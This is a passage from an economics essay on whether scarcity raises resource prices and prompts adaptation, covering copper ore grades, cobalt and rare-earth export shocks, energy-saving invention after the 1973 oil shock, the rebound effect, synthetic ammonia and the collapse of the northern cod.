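People who expect copper to become permanently more expensive can point to rising costs. New projects have grades about a third below those of operating mines, according to *Early stage copper projects have grades one-third below operating mines*. The same article reports that the average cost of producing a tonne of ore rose from $14 in 2007 to $21 in 2017, or about 27% after inflation. For most of the twentieth century, falling costs per tonne of ore made up for falling grades. If grades now fall while those costs rise, copper has to become more expensive. Solvent extraction, the newest of the three main methods, is also more than half a century old.

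Supply also responds slowly to a high price. BloombergNEF estimates that a new mine takes 17 years on average to reach production, so a mine begun because of the 2026 price would open in about 2043. Expanding an existing mine is faster, but this is not always enough to keep output from falling. In Chile, the largest producer, the copper commission expected output to fall by 8.4% in 2026, partly because of lower ore grades, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *Chile copper outlook worsens as price forecast rises* (2026).

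Sceptics reply that the high price has had little to do with geology. In S&P Global's *Period of elevated copper prices overextended* (January 2026), analysts blamed tariffs, disruptions and speculation, and one called a price of about $13,000 unsustainable. The price then rose further and stayed above that level for much of the year, so the analysts were at least too early. But its fall of almost 16% in November, during a sell-off in AI shares, is hard to explain by changes in the ore.

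Low grades are also partly a choice, because better machinery makes it profitable to dig huge deposits of poor ore. The average grade would therefore fall even if no rich ore had run out. Miners still find rich deposits. Kamoa-Kakula in Congo opened in 2021 on ore of around 5% copper, and Congo's copper exports are now approaching Chile's. AME expects the world average grade to hold steady at about 0.56% for some years.

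The 2026 record therefore seems to result more from tariffs, accidents and slow construction than from a global shortage of ore. That is little comfort to someone building a power grid in the 2030s, since a shortage of mines can last many years. It is much less certain that costs will keep rising after new mines open, and the best reason to think they might is the increase in energy use since the 1970s.

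### Energy, water and tailings

A flat price can also leave out costs that grow as the ore gets poorer. Mining companies pay for their energy but usually not for the full damage from their emissions, which were about 4.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of copper in the 2010s. A tax of $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide would add about $450 to the cost of a tonne of copper, less than 4% of its price in late 2026. Including climate damage would therefore not change the price history much.

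Water is harder to price. A flotation mill uses about 0.6 cubic metres of water per tonne of ore, so a tonne of copper takes about 34 cubic metres from ore that is 2% copper and 137 from ore that is 0.5%. Some Chilean mines now pay to desalinate seawater and pump it up from the coast, and the copper price includes that expense. A mine that draws on a river or groundwater may pay far less than the water is worth to nearby farmers.

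Tailings, the wet powder left after flotation, are probably the largest unpriced risk. At a grade of 0.5%, each tonne of copper leaves about 226 tonnes of tailings, compared with 54 at 2%. Companies usually store them behind dams, which have to hold long after the mine has stopped earning money. In 2014 a dam at the Mount Polley copper and gold mine in British Columbia broke and released about 25 million cubic metres of water and tailings into nearby lakes and streams. Buyers of copper pay for building such dams, but people downstream bear much of the risk that one will fail.

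## Sudden supply cuts in cobalt and rare earths

A war or an export ban can threaten the supply of a metal within weeks, whereas copper ore got poorer over more than a century, which gave miners and manufacturers time to adapt. After rebels invaded part of Zaire in 1978, the price of cobalt rose more than fivefold in seven months and took about five years to fall back. After China restricted exports of rare earths in 2010, some prices rose about elevenfold, then fell back within three years. China and Congo introduced new export controls in 2025. By November 2026, the price of cobalt had fallen far below its peak, but the prices of some rare earths were still rising.

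### Cobalt after the invasion of Shaba

Cobalt keeps alloys strong at high temperatures, so manufacturers use it in jet engines and cutting tools. They also use it in magnets and pigments. In 1975 Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of Congo, mined almost half the world's supply, most of it in the province of Shaba. About 5,000 rebels invaded Shaba in May 1978. *Material Availability and the Supply Chain*, by Alonso, Field and colleagues, reports that the rebels cut the power to the mines around Kolwezi for five days. One mine flooded and took two months to return to full capacity. The rebels left after about two weeks, and Zaire still produced more cobalt in 1978 than in an average year from 1975 to 1977.

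The monthly average price still rose from $8 a pound before the invasion to $45 seven months later, according to *Cobalt Supply Security*. Demand was strong, Zaire's inventories were low and shipments were late, so buyers panicked and ordered more than they needed. The US government held 41 million pounds of cobalt, more than two years of American use, but was keeping it for a war. It had stopped selling cobalt to manufacturers in 1976, which removed a second source of supply shortly before the crisis. It bought more in 1981, after the price had roughly halved.

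Only some users could do without cobalt. Alonso and colleagues compare average American cobalt use in 1975–1977 with that in 1979–1981. Use fell by about a third in electrical equipment, mostly magnets, and by two thirds in ceramics. It rose by two thirds in transport because airlines were ordering more jet engines. Many magnets were made of alnico, an alloy of aluminium, nickel and cobalt. Loudspeaker makers switched to ferrite, a cheap ceramic based on iron oxide that contains no cobalt. Ferrite is weaker, so the magnets had to be larger. Where size and weight mattered, manufacturers chose samarium-cobalt magnets, which are strong enough to do the same job with less cobalt. Both substitutes already existed, which is probably why the switch was quick.

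Recycling grew from 2.8% of American cobalt consumption in 1977 to 6.9% in 1980. Producers flew some cobalt out of Africa to shorten delivery times, and Zambia opened a new refinery in December 1979. American companies considered reopening a mine in Idaho and collecting metal-rich nodules from the ocean floor, but the cobalt price fell before either became worthwhile.

Shedd's *Cobalt*, a US Geological Survey price history, gives average yearly prices of $5.62 a pound in 1977, $32.83 in 1979 and $5.76 in 1983. Adjusted for inflation, cobalt was more than a third cheaper in 1983 than in 1977, before the crisis. The recession of 1981–1982 accounts for some of the fall. But Barbera's *Cobalt* (1982), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, estimates that substitution, thrift and recycling had already cut American demand by 19% between 1977 and 1979.

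### Short-run and long-run elasticity

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which use changes when the price rises by 1%. Barbera estimated a long-run elasticity of −0.32 for cobalt overall, −0.41 for its use in magnets and −0.17 for its use in jet engines. He found that moderate price changes had little effect on use in the short run.

Suppose the short-run elasticity is −0.1 and supply falls by 10%. If each elasticity stays constant,

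new price ÷ old price = 0.9^(1 ÷ elasticity).

At first, the price has to rise to 2.9 times its old level for users to cut their cobalt use by a tenth. Once they have had time to redesign their products, 1.4 times the old price is enough. If a tenth of the supply is lost, cobalt that cost $10 a pound therefore jumps to $29 and later falls to $14, even if nobody replaces the lost supply.

By the same formula, the producers' price rise from $5.50 to $25 would eventually have cut demand by almost 40%. Barbera's 19% suggests that users had made about half of the full adjustment by 1979. This is a rough guide, because few of the price changes behind his elasticities were close to that large.

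Supply responds slowly too. Most cobalt is a by-product of copper or nickel, and a company will not dig a new copper mine just because cobalt is expensive. When cobalt prices rose again in 1994 and 1995, companies started projects that needed three to six years to produce any cobalt. *The cobalt market revisited* finds that the market has adjusted only slightly to supply risk, not enough to overcome by-product supply, Congo's abundant cheap ore and cobalt's technical advantages. Congo's share of cobalt mining fell to about 31% by 2004, then grew to about three quarters in the 2020s. Users learned to economise during the crisis, but once the price had fallen they had little reason to pay more for cobalt from somewhere safer.

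### China's rare-earth quotas of 2010

InTeGrate's *Unit 2 Reading* describes how the cobalt crisis also encouraged researchers to look for a strong magnet without cobalt. By 1984 General Motors and the Japanese company Sumitomo had each developed one from neodymium, iron and boron. Neodymium is a rare earth, one of 17 metals that are fairly common in the earth's crust but hard to separate from each other. Other rare earths polish glass and improve the catalysts in oil refineries. By 2009 China produced 97% of the world's rare earths, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *An Economic Assessment of China’s Rare Earth Policy*.

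China had been tightening its export limits on rare earths since 2005, and it cut the quota for 2010 by about 40%. That September a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese coastguard ships near disputed islands, and Chinese exporters reportedly stopped shipments to Japan for several weeks. FPRI's *Digging Deeper* (2019) reports that the quotas raised some prices by as much as 1,000%. The US Government Accountability Office had warned that rebuilding an American supply chain might take up to 15 years, according to Gizmodo's *How China's Rare Earth Weapon Went From Boom to Bust*. But by 2013 most prices were only slightly higher than before the quotas.

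Most of the early response came from users. Refineries switched to catalysts with less lanthanum or none, though they got slightly less petrol from each barrel. Glass makers recycled their cerium polishing powder instead of washing it away. Magnet makers found ways to use less dysprosium, which helps magnets keep their strength when hot. By November 2011 Chinese exporters had used only about half of that year's quota, so for many rare earths the quota no longer limited exports.

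Smuggling also undermined the quotas. Human Progress, a free-market organisation, argues in *China's Rare Earths Aren't as Rare as You Think* that Beijing could not police thousands of small miners, whose output left through neighbouring countries. *Market structure and economic sanctions* (Gholz and Hughes, 2021) also treats the episode as market adjustment. The timing supports this view, because the United States, Japan and the European Union complained to the World Trade Organization only in 2012, and China kept its quotas until 2015.

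New supply arrived late. The American company Molycorp spent heavily on its mine at Mountain Pass in California, and the Australian company Lynas built a refinery in Malaysia. SupplyChainBrain's *Why China's Action on Rare Earth Minerals Might Backfire* reports that in November 2010 Molycorp expected the market to stay tight even with both companies at full production, and gives a forecast that world demand would reach 225,000 tons in 2015. Recorded output that year was only about 130,000 tons. The reductions in rare earth use that ended the shortage had also eliminated the market for much of the new supply. Lynas began refining in late 2012, when prices had been falling for more than a year, and survived partly because its Japanese lenders, one of them a state agency, eased the terms of its loans. Molycorp went bankrupt in 2015 and closed its mine.

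### Rare earths since April 2025

In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and yttrium. Within two months Ford had closed a factory in Chicago for a week and Suzuki had stopped making its Swift car in Japan, both for lack of parts. China announced much broader controls in October 2025 but suspended them the next month after a summit with the United States. The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the suspension now runs until 10 January 2027. The April licensing requirement remains in force.

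The shortage outside China has worsened. Dysprosium oxide cost 6.8 times as much in Europe as in China at the end of June 2026 and 16.3 times as much by the end of September, according to Investing News Network's *Rare Earths in 2026* (2026). By 17 November the European price was about $4,875 a kilogram, nearly 22 times the Chinese price, according to finanzen.at's *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?* (2026). The same article reports that yttrium oxide for jet-engine coatings cost $1,650 in North America and $9 in China, and that Chinese shipments of the controlled materials to the United States had fallen by 75%. Japan received no dysprosium or terbium oxide from China in the first part of 2026, according to customs data available that autumn.

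American policy has also raised these prices. From January 2027 the Pentagon cannot buy magnets containing Chinese rare earths, so its suppliers have been bidding for material from other countries. Manufacturers had also probably made the easiest savings after 2010, when quotas covered cheap materials that many users wasted. The 2025 licences cover heavy rare earths, which magnet makers were already using sparingly.

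### Congo's cobalt ban and quotas

Congo banned cobalt exports in February 2025 because the price had fallen to a nine-year low of about $22,000 a tonne. In October it replaced the ban with quotas of 96,600 tonnes a year for 2026 and 2027, or 48% of the country's 2024 output, according to S&P Global's *Congo's export quotas squeeze cobalt supply as Indonesia's ramps up* (2025). Administrative delays kept the first truck from leaving until January 2026. By then cobalt metal cost more than $56,000 a tonne.

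MiningMX's *DRC to reinstate cobalt export ban to counter price collapse* (2026) reports that the price of cobalt hydroxide, Congo's main export, more than quadrupled and then almost halved after April 2026. The price fell even though Congo exported only 61,441 tons in the first nine months of the year, against more than 145,000 in the same months of 2024. The Congolese regulator blamed slower consumption, larger inventories and speculation. Shipments had also recovered in the second quarter after almost stopping a year earlier, so some of the fall came from the end of the most severe part of the restriction.

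Congo responded with a second export ban from 30 November, which the regulator will review after four months. Cobalt on the London Metal Exchange rose from $33,080 to $43,855 a tonne before the ban began, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *Cobalt jumps 33% ahead of Congo export ban* (2026). As in 1978, the metal itself was not scarce. The research firm CRU estimated in June that miners had stockpiled more than 200,000 tons inside Congo, as MiningMX's *Congo to claw back unused cobalt quotas* (2026) reports. That is about two years of quotas. The Chinese company CMOC had kept its cobalt output at record levels because the metal costs it little to produce alongside copper, while its rival Glencore had halved its cobalt production.

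### Market correction or industrial policy?

High cobalt prices probably sped up changes that would have happened anyway. S&P Global predicted in December 2025 that they would encourage recycling, cobalt-free batteries and production in Indonesia, and demand did weaken during 2026. But battery makers were already adopting cobalt-free designs because they were cheaper. Indonesia's cobalt is a by-product of nickel, and companies had begun many of the new plants there before Congo's first ban.

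Industrial policy explains more of the new supply of rare earths. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which now owns Mountain Pass, and guaranteed it $110 a kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium for ten years. If the market price is $100, the government pays the other $10. Prices outside China fell below the guaranteed price in the third quarter of 2026, and MP recorded $8.1 million of income from the guarantee. By October Lynas had minimum prices for more than half its output, some through a venture involving a Japanese state agency. Government buying has been less steady for cobalt. The Pentagon offered in August 2025 to buy up to 7,500 tonnes over five years, but cancelled the tender two months later.

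Dysprosium sells outside China for 22 times the Chinese price, but that may not attract enough investment, because Chinese officials created the shortage and can end it. A refinery takes years to build and could open just after Beijing relaxes its licences, and lenders remember Molycorp. A guaranteed price protects investors against that risk. It also helps fund a second supplier, which makes every manufacturer safer, including those that keep buying from China, so no single buyer has much reason to pay for one. However, taxpayers may end up supporting these mines long after the danger has passed.

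The view that markets relieve scarcity is at least half right for cobalt. High prices have led users of rare earths to look for other suppliers, but governments are bearing much of the risk of creating those suppliers.

### How long the responses took

The cobalt times below start from the invasion of Shaba in May 1978, and the rare earth times start from China's dispute with Japan in September 2010.

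| Response | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Producers fly cobalt to customers | Months |
| Refineries and glass makers save rare earths | About 1 year |
| Recycled share of American cobalt use doubles | 1 to 2 years |
| Cobalt use in magnets falls by a third | 1 to 3 years |
| Lynas starts refining in Malaysia | Just over 2 years |
| Most rare-earth prices return almost to their old level | 2 to 3 years |
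| Cobalt returns to its 1977 price | About 5 years |
| Companies develop neodymium magnets | 5 to 6 years |

According to Barbera, American manufacturers in the early 1980s typically kept enough cobalt for four to six months. That was long enough to wait for a delayed shipment, but not to redesign a magnet or build a refinery. In 2025 some car factories ran short of parts within two months. The market for heavy rare earths is also taking longer to recover than the rare earth market did after 2010. Prices peaked within about a year that time, but the price of dysprosium in Europe was still rising 19 months after China introduced its licences.

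## Energy-saving invention after the 1973 oil shock

Flat metal prices cannot show whether high prices prompt invention, so economists have studied what inventors did after a large price rise that had little to do with technology. Oil is the standard case. Arab producers cut exports in October 1973, and the price of crude roughly quadrupled within months. It more than doubled again after the Iranian revolution of 1979, then roughly halved in 1986. Patent records, shop catalogues and national statistics all point to more energy-saving invention after 1973, but how much of the increase was due to the price is less certain.

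### Why would a price steer inventors?

The British economist John Hicks proposed the theory of induced innovation in *The Theory of Wages* (1932). He called a change in relative prices "itself a spur to invention", especially invention that saves whatever has become more expensive. Newell, Jaffe and Stavins started from this passage in *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change* (1999) and tested the theory on household appliances.

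The economist W. E. G. Salter objected in 1960 that a firm wants to reduce its total costs, not any particular cost. A machine that saves £100 of wages is worth as much to the firm as one that saves £100 of coal, even if coal has just doubled in price. On this view, expensive energy makes firms switch to existing methods that use less of it, but gives inventors no special reason to work on saving energy.

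Charles Kennedy answered in 1964 that inventors have to choose between projects. Suppose a research team can cut either labour per unit of output by 1% or energy per unit by 5%. If labour is 65% of costs and energy 5%, the labour project lowers total cost by 0.65% and the energy project by only 0.25%. If the price of energy then triples before anyone has found a way to use less, energy becomes about 14% of costs and labour 59%, so the energy project saves 0.68% and the labour project 0.59%. A firm that cares only about its total costs therefore switches to the energy project. Kennedy did not explain what determines the choice of projects, or who pays for the research.

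Yujiro Hayami and Vernon Ruttan applied the idea to farming in *Agricultural Development* (1971). Between 1880 and 1960, American farmers had plenty of land but few workers, and they mechanised. Japanese farmers had little land, and they adopted rice varieties that yielded more when heavily fertilised. Much of the research came from public institutes, which do not profit from their inventions, but Hayami and Ruttan argued that farmers pressed them for inventions that saved whatever was scarce. Comparing two countries with different crops and climates is a weak test of this argument, but it offers an explanation of how scarcity could steer research without a profit motive.

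### Acemoglu's price and market-size effects

Daron Acemoglu gave the theory its modern form, called directed technical change, in articles from 1998 and 2002. In his model, inventors sell improved equipment to the users of a particular input, and they choose the input they expect to bring the most profit. *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, 2022) applies this model to energy. The profit from energy-saving research is then proportional to total spending on energy, which is price times quantity.

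Scarcity therefore pulls inventors in two directions. When energy becomes scarce its price rises, so each unit saved is worth more. This is the price effect. But people also use less energy, so there is a smaller market for equipment that saves it. This is the market-size effect. Which of them is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs. If the supply of energy falls by 10% relative to everything else, and technology has not yet changed, then

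new relative spending on energy ÷ old = 0.9^(1 − 1 ÷ elasticity).

Spending on energy rises by 11% if the elasticity is 0.5, because users need energy badly enough to pay a much higher price, and falls by 5% if it is 2, because they switch to something else. Research therefore favours the scarce input when the elasticity is below one and the abundant input when it is above one.

When the elasticity of substitution between inputs is below one, the process also corrects itself. Better engines make a given amount of fuel go further, much as a larger supply would, so spending on fuel falls and inventors return to other work. When the elasticity is above one, each improvement enlarges the market for the input that is already ahead. Economists use this second case to study competition between clean and fossil energy.

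The theory also implies that there should have been little energy-saving invention before 1973. In the model in *Fueling Growth when Oil Peaks* (André and Smulders, 2012), the supply of energy at first grows faster than the supply of labour, so energy becomes relatively cheaper and saving it less profitable. The incentive reverses only after oil production peaks.

### Popp's energy patents

Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, tested the theory on American patents from 1970 to 1994 in 11 technologies for supplying or saving energy, including fuel cells and the recovery of waste heat. He dated each patent by its application date, which is closer to the time of the research than the approval date. He also measured energy patents as a percentage of all successful domestic applications, so that a general boom in patenting would not look like a boom in energy research.

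Looking back on the results, Popp (2003), in *Lessons From Patents*, gives a long-run elasticity of 0.354. If the price of energy doubles and stays there, energy's share of patents eventually rises by about 28%. Inventors in his model judge future prices by past ones, and each year counts for 0.829 as much as the year after it. This gives

share of the full effect after *n* years = 1 − 0.829^*n*.

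Half of the effect occurs within 3.7 years and about 85% within ten. The average delay is 4.9 years, similar to the five or six years companies took to develop neodymium magnets after the cobalt crisis. (Popp labels 3.7 years the mean and 4.9 the median, but his coefficient implies the reverse.)

Americans applied for 10 solar energy patents in 1972, 36 in 1973 and 218 in 1975. The oil embargo began only in October 1973, so part of the 1973 increase probably came before it.

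The price alone does not explain the pattern. In most of the technologies, patenting peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices went on rising until 1981. Popp's explanation is that the best ideas were running out. To test it, he needed a measure of how useful existing knowledge was to inventors, and he took one from the citations in which a patent lists the earlier inventions it builds on. Popp (1999), in a draft of *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, sets out the method. For patents in one technology, granted in one year and open to citation by those of a later year,

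probability of citation = citations made ÷ (earlier patents × later patents).

If 100 patents from 1980 make 60 citations to 200 patents from 1975, the probability is 60 ÷ 20,000, or 0.3%. This depends partly on age, since news of an invention takes time to spread and the invention then becomes obsolete. Popp therefore fitted

probability = usefulness × citing habits × e^(−*β*₁ × age) × (1 − e^(−*β*₂ × age)),

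where *β*₁ is the speed at which knowledge becomes obsolete and *β*₂ the speed at which it spreads. Citing habits cover changes at the patent office and differences between technologies. What remains is the usefulness of each year's patents to later inventors, and in most of the technologies it fell over time. In the draft, changes in usefulness moved patenting by 6.8% in an average year, and changes in price by 3.4%.

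The price effect depends heavily on this measure. When Popp replaced it with a simple time trend, higher energy prices appeared to reduce patenting. He has good reason to prefer citations, since usefulness did not decline steadily, but energy prices may themselves affect the measure. If expensive oil led people to patent many mediocre ideas, later inventors would cite those patents less often, and knowledge would seem to be running out when only the average quality of patents had fallen.

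As Dechezleprêtre and Hémous point out, all of Popp's technologies also faced the same national energy price, so he could not separate the effect of price from the effects of other changes in the same years. Later researchers compared places and firms that faced different prices. Ley, Stucki and Woerter used industry data from 18 rich countries over 30 years and found that 10% higher energy prices over the previous five years went with 3.4% more green inventions, almost exactly Popp's result. Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2016) studied car makers, which face different fuel prices because they sell in different countries. According to Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, that study found that 10% higher fuel prices went with about 3% more patents for making combustion engines more efficient. The agreement between such different methods is the best evidence that fuel prices influence what people invent.

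But a patent saves no energy until someone uses it, and most patents have little commercial value. In earlier work on 13 energy-intensive industries, Popp estimated that the median patent eventually saved $14.5 million of energy, while the industries spent about $2.25 million on research per patent. About a third of the fall in energy use after a price rise came from new inventions, and the rest came from using other inputs instead of energy.

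### Air conditioners in the Sears catalogue

Newell and colleagues looked at products instead of patents. From Sears catalogues and other records for 1958 to 1993, they collected the price, energy use and capacity of 1,425 models of room air conditioner, central air conditioner and gas water heater. For the simplest product they fitted

log cost = *a* + *b*₁ × log energy use + *b*₂ × log capacity,

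and let the coefficients change over time. The coefficient *b*₁ is normally negative, because a model that uses less energy costs more to make. If it is −0.4, using 10% less energy adds about 4% to the cost.

Invention can reduce *a*, which makes every model cheaper, or move *b*₁ towards zero, which makes efficiency cheaper to add. Manufacturers can also offer more of the efficient models they already know how to make. Energy prices had no detectable effect on the overall pace of invention, but they changed its direction for only some products and changed which of the feasible models manufacturers offered. Salter would have expected the change in models offered, since it requires no invention.

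The table divides the improvement in the average model's energy efficiency since 1973 by cause.

| | Room air conditioners, to 1993 | Central air conditioners, to 1988 | Gas water heaters, to 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total improvement | 29.7% | 58.9% | 11.2% |
| Due to energy prices | 8.2% | 16.1% | 5.1% |
| Due to efficiency standards | 7.1% | No standards yet | 7.6% |
| Due to neither | 12.7% | 36.8% | −1.1% |

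The causes interact, so the parts do not add up exactly to the totals. Prices account for between a quarter and a half of the improvement. The estimates are rough, and for room air conditioners the margin of error includes no price effect. For both kinds of air conditioner, the largest part of the improvement had no identified cause. Some of it may have come from government research, which Newell and colleagues did not measure.

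Their most useful finding may be that the efficiency of some appliances responded more to energy prices once the appliances carried energy labels. American law required these labels on room air conditioners and water heaters by 1980. Before the labels appeared, changes in energy prices had no statistically clear effect on the efficiency of these products, and afterwards they had a substantial one. A manufacturer earns nothing from saving electricity if customers can't tell which model saves it. Central air conditioners responded to prices even without labels, perhaps because people think harder about a larger purchase.

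### The American economy as a whole

Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2019), in *Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity*, looked for the same response in national statistics. They describe American output, *q*, by

*q* = [(1 − *γ*)(*A* *k*^*α* *l*^(1−*α*))^((*ε*−1)/*ε*) + *γ*(*A*ₑ *e*)^((*ε*−1)/*ε*)]^(*ε*/(*ε*−1)).

Here *k* is capital, *l* is labour and *e* is energy from oil, gas and coal. *A* measures how productively the economy uses capital and labour, and *A*ₑ how efficiently it uses energy. The weights *α* and *γ* are constants. The elasticity of substitution is *ε*, and as it approaches zero the formula reduces to

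*q* = the smaller of *A* *k*^*α* *l*^(1−*α*) and *A*ₑ *e*.

Production then requires inputs in fixed proportions. A factory that is short of fuel cannot produce more by adding workers, and it can use less fuel only by producing less or by raising *A*ₑ.

Spending on fossil energy, as a share of output, rose and fell almost in step with its price, which is evidence that the elasticity is very low. If firms could have switched quickly to other inputs when energy prices rose, they would have bought less energy and the share would have been steadier. Hassler and colleagues use an elasticity of 0.02 for their main illustration. At that value, doubling the energy price reduces energy use relative to other inputs by only about 1.4% until technology improves.

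With the elasticity fixed, they could calculate energy efficiency, *A*ₑ, for each year. It grew by 0.1% a year from 1949 to 1973 and by 2.54% a year from 1973 to 2009. Over 20 years, the earlier rate would reduce the energy needed per unit of output by 2%, and the later rate would reduce it by 39% (1 ÷ 1.0254^20 ≈ 0.61).

Energy can thus be almost impossible to replace within a year but fairly easy to save over decades. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021) note in *Finite Resources and the World Economy* that this difference also helps explain why resource prices are so volatile.

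The sudden change in 1973 is striking, but *A*ₑ measures more than energy-saving technology. With an elasticity this close to zero, it is almost the same as output divided by fossil energy. It therefore rises when spending shifts from goods such as steel to services such as haircuts, or when a steelworks moves abroad, even if nobody invents anything. Hassler and colleagues checked manufacturing separately and found a similar but less pronounced change, so the growth of services does not explain all of it. They also leave out nuclear and hydroelectric power, so a new reactor counts as energy saving. Nuclear power grew from about 1% of American energy use in 1973 to almost 9% in 2009, but the shift away from fossil fuels accounts for only about 0.3 of the 2.5 percentage points a year.

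They forecast that spending on fossil energy will settle at around 7% of output, while consumption grows by about 1.9% a year. In the same model, energy spending would eventually reach 100% of output if efficiency did not respond to scarcity. The published version, *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2021), also concludes that consumption can keep growing even if energy prices rise forever. This assumes that efficiency can improve without limit, but furnaces and engines have physical limits. Improvement of 2.54% a year would make the economy twelve times as efficient after a century.

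### Fuel-economy rules and public research

After 1973, efficiency rules changed as well as prices. In 1975 Congress required car makers to reach an average of 27.5 miles per gallon by 1985, about twice the 1974 figure. In *CAFE or Price?* (1990), David Greene judged these rules to be perhaps twice as important to manufacturers as the price of petrol. Standards were also at least as important as prices for the efficiency of water heaters. The rules were a reaction to the oil shock, so scarcity caused some of these savings through legislation as well as through the market.

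Federal spending on energy research grew quickly in the 1970s and fell sharply after Ronald Reagan became president in 1981. The cuts cannot explain why patenting peaked when it did, because patenting began to decline under Jimmy Carter, when political support for energy research was at its highest. Popp tried to measure the effect of federal spending, but in his draft the estimate changes sign when he leaves out the usefulness of existing knowledge, so it is weak evidence. Sabrina Howell (2017) provides better evidence from a later period, comparing small firms that narrowly won energy research grants from the US government with firms that narrowly missed them. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous report that the winners went on to patent more.

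Fuel prices have a similar effect on invention in comparisons across countries and companies, which rules and grants cannot easily explain. It seems likely that fuel prices caused a substantial part of the invention after 1973, but that nobody can say precisely how much.

### What happened when energy became cheap again

If high prices cause energy-saving invention, low prices should reduce it. Christopher Knittel (2011) calculated that the fuel economy of new American cars could have risen by almost 60% between 1980 and 2006 if their weight and power had stayed the same. The actual improvement was much smaller because manufacturers used most of the progress to build heavier and more powerful cars. Engineers kept inventing after oil became cheap, but they no longer had much reason to use their inventions to save fuel.

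More recent evidence comes from natural gas, which became cheap in North America after companies learned to extract it from shale. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous report that from 2011, two years after the boom began, green patents in electricity fell substantially relative to fossil-fuel patents. In *Induced innovation, inventors and the energy transition* (2023 working paper, published in a journal in March 2025), Dugoua and Gerarden followed individual inventors. Gas is expensive to ship overseas, so it stayed cheaper in North America than elsewhere, and they could compare inventors who faced different prices. Most of the response to price came from people who already worked on clean energy. Newcomers responded less, so the number of people who know the field may limit how much invention a sudden price rise produces.

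### Research taken from other fields

New energy research can take engineers away from other work. Popp judged from American company spending between 1972 and 1998 that about half of any new energy research replaces other research. Losing that other research matters because most of the benefit of research goes to people who did not pay for it. In his model of climate policy, induced innovation raises the economic gain from the best policy by 8.3% if half of the new energy research displaces other research, 43.6% if none does, and 2.1% if all does.

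Ley and colleagues similarly found that a 10% rise in energy prices increased green inventions by 3.4% and the ratio of green to other inventions by 4.8%, which implies that other inventions fell by about 1%.

Hassler and colleagues found that progress in using capital and labour slowed when energy saving sped up. Economists have proposed many other causes for the productivity slowdown of the 1970s, so the timing only suggests a trade-off. Their model also implies that the trade-off would be small. If energy is 7% of costs, giving up 0.1 percentage points of annual progress in using capital and labour would add about 1.3 points to annual progress in energy efficiency. By that measure, the change after 1973 would have slowed progress in using capital and labour by less than 0.2 points a year.

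### The rebound effect

Jevons's claim that economical engines increase the use of coal is now called the rebound effect. Suppose a new car needs 25% less fuel per mile. Driving becomes cheaper, so people drive more. If a 1% fall in the cost of a mile increases driving by 0.2%, they drive about 6% further, and fuel use falls by 21% instead of 25%. The extra driving cancels a little under a fifth of the saving. If a 1% fall in cost increased driving by more than 1%, fuel use would rise, as Jevons feared.

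The effect is modest for American drivers. Kenneth Small and Kurt Van Dender (2007) estimated a long-run rebound of about 22% for 1966 to 2001, and less towards the end of that period. But cheaper driving leaves people with money to spend on other things that take energy to make, and better industrial equipment can speed up economic growth. Paul Brockway and colleagues (2021) reviewed estimates that try to include these wider effects and concluded that rebound may cancel more than half of the expected energy savings. These estimates vary widely because nobody can observe how an economy would have grown without the improvement.

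As with Jevons's engines, the rebound in energy use is weak while energy stays expensive. It grows stronger when the price falls and people still drive efficient cars. Inventions prompted by a shortage help lower the price, so extra use is likely to offset some of their energy savings later.

Economic growth affects total energy use at least as much as efficiency does. If efficiency improves by 2% a year while output grows by 3%, total energy use still rises by 22% in 20 years. Hassler and colleagues report that oil use per person peaked in the 1970s, in the United States and worldwide. Total world oil use has grown since then because of population growth.

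### Synthetic ammonia

Price played a smaller part in the invention of synthetic ammonia. Crops need nitrogen, and around 1900 much of the world's nitrogen fertiliser came from nitrate deposits in Chile. In 1898 the British chemist William Crookes warned that these deposits would run out within decades, and that people who lived on wheat would go hungry unless chemists learned to take nitrogen from the air. He based this warning on a forecast, as nitrate was not especially expensive at the time.

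Progress in chemistry largely determined when the solution came. Fritz Haber and his rivals measured how temperature and pressure affect the reaction of nitrogen with hydrogen, and in 1909 Haber produced a steady flow of ammonia in his laboratory. The German company BASF tested thousands of catalysts and opened a factory in 1913. It hoped to profit from selling fertiliser, so the price of nitrate mattered too. During the First World War, a British blockade cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate, which it also needed for explosives. The German government helped pay for a much larger factory at Leuna, which opened in 1917. Chile's share of the world's nitrogen supply fell from more than half in 1913 to roughly a tenth by the mid-1930s, although its deposits had not run out.

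## Fish stocks and groundwater, where scarcity did not bring conservation

In the earlier cases, a high price led people to use less of a material, find more of it or replace it. With wild fish and groundwater, high prices and better equipment have often led people to take what was left faster. Fish breed and rain refills most aquifers, so both can last indefinitely if people leave enough. But when one fisherman or farmer takes less, his neighbours can usually take what he leaves.

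### The collapse of the northern cod

People had fished for northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador for almost five centuries. For most of that time, bad weather and simple equipment kept boats away from part of the stock. The factory trawlers that arrived in the 1950s could stay at sea for months and freeze hundreds of tons of fish, and sonar helped their crews find cod. The catch peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026). By 1977 the harvestable stock was 82% smaller than in 1962, according to Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Cod Moratorium*.

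In 1977 Canada took control of the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast and excluded most foreign boats, which had taken about 80% of the record catch. The cod began to recover. Canadian owners then built a modern fleet, according to *Learning from History* (1996), a review by Canada's Fisheries Resource Conservation Council. They had borrowed to buy the trawlers and needed large catches to repay the loans. By the early 1990s boats were removing about half of Canada's catchable Atlantic cod each year. The council thought less than 20% was safe.

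The government limited catches with quotas, but it set them too high. In 1982 the fisheries department forecast that the cod could support catches of 550,000 tonnes a year. In 1989 an internal review found that the department had overestimated the stock by as much as 100%. Its scientists advised a quota of about 125,000 tonnes for that year, but ministers feared mass unemployment and set it at 235,000.

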